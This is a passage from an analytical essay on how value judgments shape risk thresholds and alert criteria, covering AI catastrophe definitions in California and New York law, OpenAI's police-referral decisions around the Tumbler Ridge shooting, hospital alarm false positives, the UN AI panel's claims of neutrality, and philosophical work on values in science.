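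The number of people in the threshold changed while the bill was in progress. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis gives more than 100 people, also with $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act changed similarly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports a threshold of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion when the governor signed the act. The same law firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the amended figure, more than 50 people. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a definition that matches California's.

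Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the bargaining in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of the bill, legislators won back some of what they had lost, and both sides expected to change the text again, largely to match California's. New York's number seems to have come down because California's was lower. Developers benefit from having a single definition, but the match doesn't show whether 50 is the right number.

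These definitions also imply values. With thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, one death or serious injury counts for as much as $10 million of property. When the threshold for people fell to 50 and the one for property stayed the same, the implied value doubled to $20 million. Legislators may never have thought of it as an exchange rate, any more than the prison doctors did. The law also counts deaths and serious injuries equally, so 51 serious injuries meet the definition but 50 deaths do not.

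Because the definition counts only harm from a "single incident", it would exclude ten attacks that each killed 40 people, although together they would kill 400. The numbers also cover only the size of a harm, so a developer still has to decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 60 people is a "material" risk.

Some companies set the threshold much higher. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its figure for people is dozens of times California's, and its figure for money is hundreds of times California's. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe". In April 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons referred to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues point out that a threshold designed for disasters on that scale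 would exclude attacks that California already counts as catastrophic.

When a threshold is stated in words, someone must also judge what the words mean. That same month, Anthropic wrote that, read literally, its upper threshold covered significant help that "many models already" gave to people making new weapons. It added that the literal reading did not match the risks it was concerned about and that it would probably revise the wording. The version that took effect in July refers instead to replacing rare experts. The new wording may well be better, but Anthropic decided what the old wording meant after it knew how its models performed, when a stricter reading would have been costly.

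A numerical threshold doesn't allow that, but it can become outdated or be unsuitable for some places. Raman and colleagues note that a rich country might withstand infrastructure damage that would be a catastrophe elsewhere. They think governments and affected communities should help set the limits, and they cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to do it. California's law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of an advanced model and of the developers it covers, but requires no such review of the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

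## When to send an alert, and to whom

A legislator can define a catastrophe by an exact dollar amount without deciding who should be warned that one may be coming, or how soon. Rivera and Holt have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they still need a criterion for sending alerts about the 26 reports their office would flag each year. Companies often call this kind of criterion a "threshold" too, so people easily overlook that a score alone isn't enough to set it.

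### Urgency, credibility and specificity

Suppose three reports reach the office on the same morning, each with a score of 85. An anonymous caller has threatened to shut down a named hospital at noon but shows no sign of knowing how, so the threat is urgent and specific but not very credible. A skilled criminal group has been discussing an attack on "some hospital" next year. That threat is credible but neither urgent nor specific. A technician has found an intruder's program idle on a clinic's server, a danger that is credible and specific, but nobody can tell how urgent it is. The office would pass on none of these reports if it required urgency, specificity and credibility together, and all of them if it required only one.

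The choice of recipient involves other values. If the office tells the police about a suspect, it may protect patients, but the suspect loses some privacy as soon as an officer reads the file, and may later lose her liberty. If it tells every hospital, it takes technicians' attention away from other work. If it becomes known for passing on whatever it hears, people may stop trusting it with reports. Even a designer who cared only about safety would have to consider technicians' attention, because those who receive too many warnings may ignore an important one.

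### The account that OpenAI banned

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted another 27 people wounded. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told the police.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned the account but made no referral because, "based on what we could see at that time", it did not find "credible and imminent planning". After the police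 named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and gave it to investigators.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, adds that over several days the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

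The system flagged the account and people read the conversations, so the threshold worked. The dispute is about the criterion for alerting the police. OpenAI's standard for telling the police was stricter than its standard for banning a user, and this user qualified only for a ban. A ban keeps someone from using a product, at least until she opens another account, but it doesn't warn anyone else about her.

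### How OpenAI's criterion changed

In June 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only if it found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible", with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Staff now consider that a user may be close to violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" with ChatGPT. She wrote that under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police "if it were discovered today".

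The revised rule still requires an imminent and credible risk, so the main change is in what staff accept as evidence of one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the review process. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context. The reviewers may dismiss it, ban the user or send the case to investigators, who assess the risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI does not list those criteria, so an outsider can't work out how it would treat a particular conversation.

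O'Leary dated the revision to "several months" before her letter. By the time Global News published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, it had asked OpenAI exactly when the change was made. OpenAI had left similar questions unanswered the day before. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the looser criterion to accounts it had already banned. If it made the change before February 10, reviewing those accounts might have led it to refer the shooter's account to the police in time. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, lists a review of previously flagged accounts among the commitments that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made after the attack.

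For other dangers, OpenAI chooses other recipients. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company as saying it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. If a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents without showing them the conversation. It also plans some responses that involve no outsider. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken police visit, so the company can reasonably require less evidence before pausing an account.

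### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the revised criteria led to more referrals, or how many of the referrals concerned people who meant no harm.

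OpenAI also said that its referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. A condition of his release on August 13 was that he stay away from his son. (His detention must have begun in June, before the quarter that OpenAI's figure covers.)

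The suspect's lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show whether he was planning a crime, writing fiction or following the chatbot's suggestions. Whoever writes an alert criterion has to decide how much of a conversation to send. A fuller record is fairer to the suspect in one way, but it exposes more of his private life.

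### Other companies' criteria

Google has long told users that it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention, so its policy allows referrals over suicide risk, which OpenAI has ruled out. Meta's rules for Facebook commit it to working with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Neither company's wording requires the danger to be imminent, but both wrote these rules for older services such as email and social networks. Meta's term "genuine" also leaves as much room for judgment as "credible".

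The law leaves most of these decisions to the companies. Under Canadian privacy law, a company "may" disclose personal information if it sees a risk of significant harm, as Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* explains, but it is not required to. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but lets them decide whether to report a threat to someone's life.

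All these rules concern individual users. Google DeepMind's standard for warning governments about one of its own models applies only when there is a danger to the public as a whole.

### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of a girl critically wounded at the school sued OpenAI in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March, alleging that the company had "specific knowledge" that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan a mass attack (Fortune, 2026). Seven more victims' families sued in April, and on September 2 people who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints in a federal court in San Francisco. Later that month, Moon (2026) reported that the province had sued too, in *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

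The September complaints contain the most serious claims about how OpenAI made its decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the allegation that the company's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the police, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. The plaintiffs say that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. Claims Journal (2026) quotes a further allegation that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation" or was "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand". Futurism reports that earlier suits alleged OpenAI gave banned users instructions for opening a new account.

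OpenAI disputes this account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said they report to him, not Lehane, and denied that political or public relations factors played a part. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

### The case for a lower bar and the case against

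David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, thinks OpenAI "tragically missed the mark". He wants a national minimum standard for reporting because companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". Solomon said Canadians expect AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026).

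Another reason to set a lower bar for alerts is that the police may have information the company lacks. OpenAI's reviewers could see only the conversations. The Wall Street Journal reports that local officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A message that looks like fantasy to a reviewer may seem more serious to an officer who has taken guns out of the writer's house. A company that waits until its own evidence is convincing will never send the weaker evidence that the police could have combined with what they knew.

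Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lowering the threshold for reporting users to police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) warns that if the threshold is too low, users "could face police investigations or worse", and that the same duty to report would presumably extend to email and text messages. Geist thinks OpenAI should have to publish its standards, and that people should judge the company by whether it followed them. Sharon Polsky, who heads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that mandatory reporting would require companies to watch and disclose private conversations on a large scale, and that it is a last resort that does nothing to make the chatbot itself safer.

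OpenAI already scans conversations, so lowering the threshold for referrals would not by itself create new surveillance. A legal duty to report threats might, because a company penalized for every missed threat would have good reason to scan more conversations and keep more data.

Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, worries that people tell chatbots about their distress because the conversation feels private, and that if it can lead to a police visit, "the most vulnerable users may stop disclosing". He acknowledges that nobody has studied this effect. It could be serious, because a user who stops writing about violent thoughts also stops receiving advice to seek help, and the monitor loses its only sign of danger.

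### What alerts cost the people who receive them

Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people type into chatbots. A referral takes officers' time even if the user never finds out. Hospitals have better data on this kind of burden.

Epic, which sells software for patient records, built a sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the alarm caught 843 of these cases, or 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, so about seven of every eight flags were false.

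Doctors also learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. Only 183 of the sepsis patients the system flagged had not received antibiotics promptly. A doctor who followed up every alert would have found one such patient for about every 38 patients flagged.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the alarm before they use it. In 2022 the company released an overhauled version that defines the onset of sepsis differently, and advised hospitals to train it on their own records. The Michigan figures therefore describe an older product, but the problem is general. A nurse who finds nothing wrong seven times out of eight has some reason to answer the next alarm more slowly. A police force that received thousands of chatbot referrals might also slow down, in which case a lower threshold for referral would produce more warnings but delay the response to the most serious ones.

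Choosing who receives alerts can reduce this burden. A hospital could have one nurse screen every alert, so that the others hear only about patients who look ill. The screening nurse would need her own criterion for passing alerts on, and would sometimes dismiss an alert about a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

### Why misses become public

After the Tumbler Ridge attack, journalists, ministers and lawyers traced the killings back to the ChatGPT account. False alarms rarely get this kind of scrutiny. A man who meant no harm may not want to tell anyone that the police questioned him, and reporters have no reason to ask. The company may never learn that its alert was wrong, because nobody can observe what he would have done without the police visit. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, describes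 the farmer's arrest as having prevented potential harm. That may be true, but the arrest would look much the same if he had never intended to hurt his son.

Suppose a looser criterion would let a company warn the police about one more planned attack each year but also send officers to the homes of 2,000 more harmless people. People would disagree about whether to accept that tradeoff. Executives who hear in detail about the attack they missed, and hear nothing from the 2,000, are likely to accept it without weighing the benefit against the harm. Zajko warned that a policy made in response to a horrific crime "may not actually be effective in preventing similar acts" and may do harm of its own.

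Before a disaster, the pressure can instead be against sending alerts. A company hears complaints from the users it bans but doesn't know of any threat it has missed. In finance, false alarms are also public, which is why the central bankers Alessi and Detken describe worry about being blamed for ending a boom. The pressure depends on which errors people can see, and police referrals are unusually private.

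OpenAI's conduct only partly fits this pattern. If O'Leary's dates are right, the company made its criteria more flexible before the attack, so the attack cannot explain that change. But after meeting Canadian ministers, it promised to keep strengthening the criteria, reassess the thresholds of its automated systems and get better at finding banned users who return. It also promised to be transparent about its reports to the police, but did not commit to counting mistaken reports.

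OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not promised to include the number of referrals by country or the number of chats it ends. Geist wants companies to publish yearly totals, which would at least show whether referrals are rising. To learn how many referrals were mistaken, a company would also need the police to report how each case ended, and even then many cases would remain uncertain.

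### Fact or value at Tumbler Ridge

The attack does not prove that OpenAI's reviewers got the facts wrong. Suppose 500 users had written equally alarming messages, and one of them would go on to kill. A reviewer who put the risk at 1 in 500 would have been right, but would still have had to decide whether to send the police to 500 homes. If the true risk was 1 in 5 and the reviewers estimated 1 in 10,000, they made a factual mistake, and almost any weighing of lives against privacy would have favoured a referral.

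The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nobody was about to be killed in June 2025. If so, the requirement that a threat be "imminent" excluded a danger that was real but distant. One reason to require imminence is that many violent plans fade, and another is that a distant threat leaves time for gentler help. How often such plans fade is a factual question, but whether a distant chance of a massacre justifies a police visit to a teenager's home is a contestable value judgment.

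OpenAI's revision also combines a factual claim with a value judgment. The factual claim is that people close to violence may not mention a target, a weapon or a date, and researchers can test it against the records of past attackers. But the company also told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes. The records can't settle how much weight each deserves. On the public evidence, the decision not to call the police rested at least partly on values, and it is unclear whether the reviewers also misread the conversations.

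O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today does not show whether the old criterion or the reviewers' judgment was at fault, because she made it already knowing what the user had done. A fairer test would have experienced threat assessors judge the user's conversations mixed in with those of several hundred other banned users, with all names removed. If most assessors found a credible and imminent plan under the old criterion, OpenAI's reviewers misjudged the facts. If they would refer this user only under the revised criterion, the old criterion was at fault, and the test would also show how many harmless users the revised criterion would refer. When BetaKit reported on the case in February, OpenAI had not given the conversations to the Canadian government or the public.

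Testing the allegation about the company's image requires other evidence, such as messages from June 2025 that show who made the decision and what reasons they gave. If leaders did consider OpenAI's reputation when deciding whether to send a warning, they relied on a value that the company does not defend and says played no part.

How much the missing alert mattered also depends on what the police would have done with it. Officers who already knew the household might have searched it for guns again, or they might only have added the alert to their existing file. OpenAI has asked the American court to send the lawsuits to Canada, partly because much of the evidence about causation is there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

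## What neutrality can mean for an oversight tool

People who distrust companies' thresholds often want a neutral body to set them. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders weighed the company's image when they decided not to call the police, a motive that a public office with no product to sell would not have had. But "neutral" can mean at least five things, and Rivera and Holt's office could achieve some of them only by giving up others.

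### Five meanings of "neutral"

A neutral office might be one whose work is free of non-epistemic values. Rivera and Holt can't run such an office, because any rule for sending alerts trades misses against false alarms. Using a vendor's default cut-off without discussing it would still be a decision, because, as Winsberg points out, people who follow a convention could always have departed from it. Only parts of the work come close to being value-free, such as counting the attacks that a chosen threshold caught.

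"Neutral" can also mean that nobody steers the result towards the answer they want. This is mostly achievable. The office can set its threshold before the year's reports arrive and hide the AI product's name from the analysts who score the reports.

Even-handedness between parties is harder, because it can mean applying the same rule to everyone or giving everyone the same protection. Suppose five of the trial year's ten attacks hit large hospitals and five hit rural clinics, which send shorter reports that are harder to score. At a threshold of 70, the office might catch four attacks on hospitals and only two on clinics. A lower threshold for clinics would even out the protection, but clinics would also get more false alarms, and the office would be treating equal scores differently.

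A warning is neutral in another sense if people with very different values would all send it. The 4,000 reports from the trial year show to what extent the office could meet this standard. For someone who considers a miss N times as bad as a false alarm, an alert makes sense for a group of reports if the group has fewer than N harmless reports for each real attack.

| Score | Reports | Real attacks | Harmless reports per attack |
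|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 26 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 40 to 69 | 183 | 3 | 60 |
| Below 40 | 3,791 | 1 | 3,790 |

Anyone with a cost ratio between 4 and 3,000 would flag the reports that score 70 or more and ignore those below 40. Rivera and Holt can therefore agree on 3,817 of the 4,000 reports, and their values matter only for the other 183. But this agreement depends on hours of lost care being the right measure of harm and on the analysts having labelled the attacks correctly. Someone also has to decide which cost ratios are reasonable.

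Finally, the office could take its values from a legitimate procedure. If parliament voted that one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the office would apply that ratio whatever its staff thought. But this might sacrifice other kinds of neutrality. Parliament could choose a ratio that few people would accept, such as 5,000, which would oblige the office to flag every report. A parliament elected mostly by city voters could decide that clinics deserve less protection. Parliament could also raise the threshold because an AI company had lobbied for fewer alerts about its product.

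### Reasons for a conclusion and reasons for caution

Values can influence a monitor without corrupting it, and Douglas offers a way to tell which influences corrupt. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she says a value plays a direct role when it is a reason for the conclusion itself, and an indirect role when it only helps someone decide how much evidence is enough.

Suppose an analyst wants a busy year to protect her office's budget, and for that reason concludes that a report describes a real attack. Her concern for the budget plays a direct role in that conclusion, although it is no evidence of an attack. When she forwards a doubtful report because patients could die if it is true, her concern for them plays an indirect role. An indirect influence shrinks as the evidence improves. Once she knows that the report is a hoax, her concern for patients gives her no reason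 to forward it. Douglas allows values a direct role when people choose what to study or rule out unethical methods, but not when they judge what the evidence shows.

Harvard and Winsberg argue that values cannot be confined to the indirect role in representational choices. Rivera, for example, prefers to measure attacks by hours of lost care rather than by cost. Even if the office knew both figures exactly for every attack, it would still have to choose a measure, and her reason would be that care matters more than money. Her value plays a direct role in that choice, rather than helping her decide whether to accept a claim on incomplete evidence.

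Douglas could answer that choosing a measure is like choosing a topic, so a direct role for values is legitimate as long as nobody picks the measure to guarantee a result. However, Rivera foresees that counting hours will move rural clinics up the list, and she wants this because their patients have nowhere else to go. A fair test is whether she would accept the ranking if it came out the other way. If the data showed that city patients lose more hours, and she then proposed a new measure that put rural clinics back on top, she would be steering the result.

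### The United Nations panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI (*Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025). It asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The United Nations describes the panel as "an early-warning system and evidence engine", so part of its purpose is to monitor risks. Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks* reports that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said the world needed an understanding of AI "grounded not in ideology, but in science".

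The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political" and promises a balanced analysis, "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". The panel could keep this promise not to steer the result, but it could not have written a report free of values, because it had to choose which risks to discuss.

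The panel says it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. It left out military AI because the General Assembly had limited the panel's work to civilian uses. The Assembly set that limit through a recognised procedure, but autonomous weapons are just as dangerous with the limit in place, and governments that relied on the panel for early warning would get no warning about them.

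Some passages also come close to giving advice. The panel writes that "more sustained processes are needed" for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and calls a platform based at the United Nations "one promising option". This may be good advice, but it depends on a view about who should have a say over AI as well as on evidence. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres told governments at the launch, "do not wait". He does not sit on the panel, so the panel did not break its mandate, but within days its non-prescriptive report had become part of a call to act.

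### Criticism of the panel's independence

A week after the panel published its report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the panel had not explained how it selected and ranked its topics. They think the report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the harms of existing systems much less thoroughly. These emphases match the research interests of some prominent members. Without doubting those members' integrity, Tucker and colleagues complain that readers can't tell whether a topic is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who sits on the panel.

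They also point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, yet draws heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. And although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, it mostly presents a broad consensus. This matters for a monitor because a government may want to act on a grave danger even if only a quarter of the experts take it seriously, and it can't do so if the report leaves their view out.

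The panel's definition of AI is a representational decision too. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier official definitions, such as the OECD's from 2019, which described AI as working towards "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio thinks the panel took a political position in trying to be neutral, because policies built on this definition may overlook the companies responsible. He acknowledges that the panel says elsewhere that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. His criticism therefore applies most strongly to governments that might copy the definition without the rest of the report.

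The panel is also meant to be even-handed between countries. The General Assembly asked for geographical and gender balance and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. That rule does not limit how many members can come from the AI industry as a whole. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, notes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

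Independence from governments can conflict with legitimacy. Oweke says developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence it. In the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary line by line, which gives them a reason to accept the findings but also a chance to soften them. Governments have less influence over a panel that excludes them, but they can also reject its findings more easily.

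Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish its method for choosing priorities, records of its deliberations, minority views and members' interests. They also want pooled funding, so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work, and a separation between the panel's scientists and its UN secretariat. These measures would make the panel harder to steer and any steering easier to detect. Readers could see the reasons for the panel's ranking of risks and dispute them, although the measures would not settle which risks deserve the most space.

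### A safety report without recommendations

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, makes a more modest claim. It "does not make specific policy recommendations", according to Australia's Department of Industry (*International AI safety report 2026*). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026) say that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who worked on the report had full discretion over its content.

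When experts don't recommend policies, a government that cares more about innovation and one that cares more about safety can both use their findings without adopting the experts' priorities. This approach resembles the proposal that scientists report only probabilities, and it has similar limits. The experts still choose which risks to describe and when the evidence is good enough to report, and a minister who reads ten pages on one risk and a paragraph on another will probably infer that the experts consider the first more urgent.

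### Disclosing the values

If a monitor can't be free of values, its designers can at least say which values they used. Some philosophers hope that when scientists disclose their values, readers who reject one can work out what the scientists would have concluded with a different one.

Winsberg's objection begins with a pedestrian who asks an expert whether he can cross the road before a truck arrives. The expert says yes, but adds that she used one brand of speed detector and would have said no with another. The pedestrian learns almost nothing from this, because both detectors might be too risky for him. He would learn more from knowing how heavily she weighs his life against getting across. If she values his life 1,234 times as much as the crossing and he values it 1,269 times as much, he can't recalculate her answer, but he knows she is about as careful as he is.

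Rivera and Holt should therefore publish their cost ratio as well as their methods. The strongest objection to relying on disclosure is still that they can't publish judgments they didn't notice making.

They could also publish results at several thresholds, as in the table of 4,000 reports. A hospital manager could then see that the office would flag 26 reports at a threshold of 70 and 209 at 40, without having to understand the score. But people could quote whichever number suits them. An AI company could cite the 26 and a campaigner the 209, both accurately. The office must still choose one threshold for the alerts it sends. Publishing results at several thresholds also does not help a reader who thinks that hours of care were the wrong measure.

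### Letting users choose the cost ratio

The office could instead let each hospital decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. This respects real differences between hospitals, but a hospital that considers only its own patients will ignore some reports that it should investigate to protect others. Suppose a report scoring between 40 and 69 justifies an alert only if a miss would do more than 60 times as much harm as a false alarm. A clinic that thinks a miss would do 20 times as much harm to its own patients would ignore the report. But if the attack would spread to three similar clinics on the same network, a miss would do 80 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the clinic should investigate.

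Winsberg's objection to using a client's values in climate estimates applies here too, and to disclosure or any other plan that requires people to tell scientists their values or scientists to disclose their own. He argues that the weights people give to outcomes are too numerous to list and often unknown to the people themselves, and that they affect every choice in building a model as well as its conclusions. The weights must also be exact, because the truck expert who is told to err on the side of safety still needs to know by how much.

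His main example is a model of how a minimum price for alcohol would affect health and spending in South Africa. The modellers divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, they could have seen whether the policy would take money from the poorest tenth and benefit the next tenth. Someone who thinks this would be terrible has reason to want ten groups, while someone who cares mostly about saving lives might prefer five, because the extra detail could distract from the number of lives saved. The choice may also depend on how much a person minds poverty today compared with poverty in 30 years. The model involved far too many choices like this for any questionnaire to cover.

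The best reply, as with Lake Mead, is that designers often need much less than an exact weight. To choose between thresholds of 40 and 70, the office needs to know only whether a hospital's cost ratio is above or below 60. A manager who is unsure whether her ratio is 150 or 400 has told the office enough, because both are above 60. The office also measured its errors without relying on anyone's opinion of them, so facts and values could be separated fairly well in this case. Winsberg's own truck example supports this reply, since he allows that a rough match of values can be a reason to trust advice.

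As with the climate models, the reply does not work for choices embedded earlier in the design, such as whether to label an unexplained computer failure as an attack.

### Involving affected people

If people can't write their values down for the designers, they might help make the design decisions. Patients, technicians and clinic managers could sit with Rivera and Holt and say whether a particular unexplained failure should count as an attack. They would not need to know their own cost ratios, because they could react to concrete cases.

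Winsberg finds this idea tempting but lists serious obstacles. Members of the public would need someone to explain the technical choices, and the designers are best able to do so, but their own values may affect the explanation. If the designers and the public then disagreed, it would be unclear whose view should prevail. The public might also reject an option because they misunderstood it rather than because it conflicted with their values.

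Rivera and Holt could reduce the first problem if both explained the choices, since each would be quick to correct the other's slant. But they would still miss any question that neither had thought of. Some affected people are also hard to find. An office can easily invite the patients of a hospital that an attacker shut down, but people and companies it wrongly suspected may never learn that it flagged them.

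### Using the public's values

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder argued in 2021 that when scientists must rely on values, they should use democratic ones, meaning the values of the public or its representatives. He did not think that openness about values was enough to earn trust, or that scientists could match the values of everyone who relies on their work. A citizen who disagrees with the public's priorities can still have reason to accept a result based on them, much as she can accept a law she voted against.

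This proposal suits a national office well, because the office acts for everyone and can apply only one rule to a shared danger. The strongest objection is that, as Winsberg notes, the values a public holds may not be the ethically best ones. If most voters cared little about prisoners or foreigners, for example, an office that adopted the voters' priorities would protect those groups less. A constitution or a law on equal treatment can limit this, but then the office is no longer following only the public's values.

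Public opinion also needs a lot of interpretation before designers can use it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers then removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and reworded the statements before training a model on them. The organisers asked how a chatbot should behave, which is an easier question than how much risk of disaster people would accept in return for the benefits of AI.

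People's answers about acceptable risk could depend heavily on the wording. Rivera and Holt's office could ask whether catching one more attack on a hospital is worth 120 days of technicians' work, or whether it should send out 180 more false alarms a year to catch three more attacks. Each false alarm occupies two technicians for a day, so both questions describe the same choice between thresholds of 40 and 70. If most people said yes to the first and no to the second, the office would not have learned what the public wants. A citizens' assembly, in which a small group chosen by lot studies a question for several days, could consider both versions and try to resolve the difference. But its members would then know much more than most of the people they represent, who might not recognise the result as their own view.

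In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations are taking these decisions away from the public. They contrast this with nuclear power, where they say elected representatives, regulators and experts largely decided what risk was acceptable. They rely on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought technologists in a democracy should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

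Their complaint about who decides is reasonable, since companies set the capability thresholds for their own models. But Starr's division of labour is too simple, because whoever measures a risk has already chosen what to count. For example, he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, because people already accept risks of that size in everyday life. In a country of 50 million, this would allow 5,000 deaths a year. A person who accepts the risk of driving because she needs to get to work may not accept an equal risk from a power station she never asked for. An engineer who treats the two risks as equivalent has made a value judgment before any politician sees the figures.

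### Several monitors or a common minimum

A government could pay for several independent monitors instead of looking for one set of values. Winsberg describes the philosopher Stephen John's proposal that several scientific groups study the same question, each from a different value perspective. Winsberg doubts that anyone could identify a group's perspective well enough to know which group to believe.

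Several monitors can still help by catching each other's mistakes. Suppose three offices each use a threshold of 70, catch six of the ten attacks a year and raise 20 false alarms, with unrelated errors. If a government sends an alert when any one office flags a report, it will catch about 9.4 attacks a year and raise about 60 false alarms. If it waits until two offices agree, it will catch about 6.5 attacks and raise almost no false alarms. Alerting on a single flag adds about 21 false alarms for each extra attack caught. Rivera would accept this, and so would Holt, who considers a miss 30 times worse than a false alarm, so the extra evidence would end their dispute without either of them changing their values.

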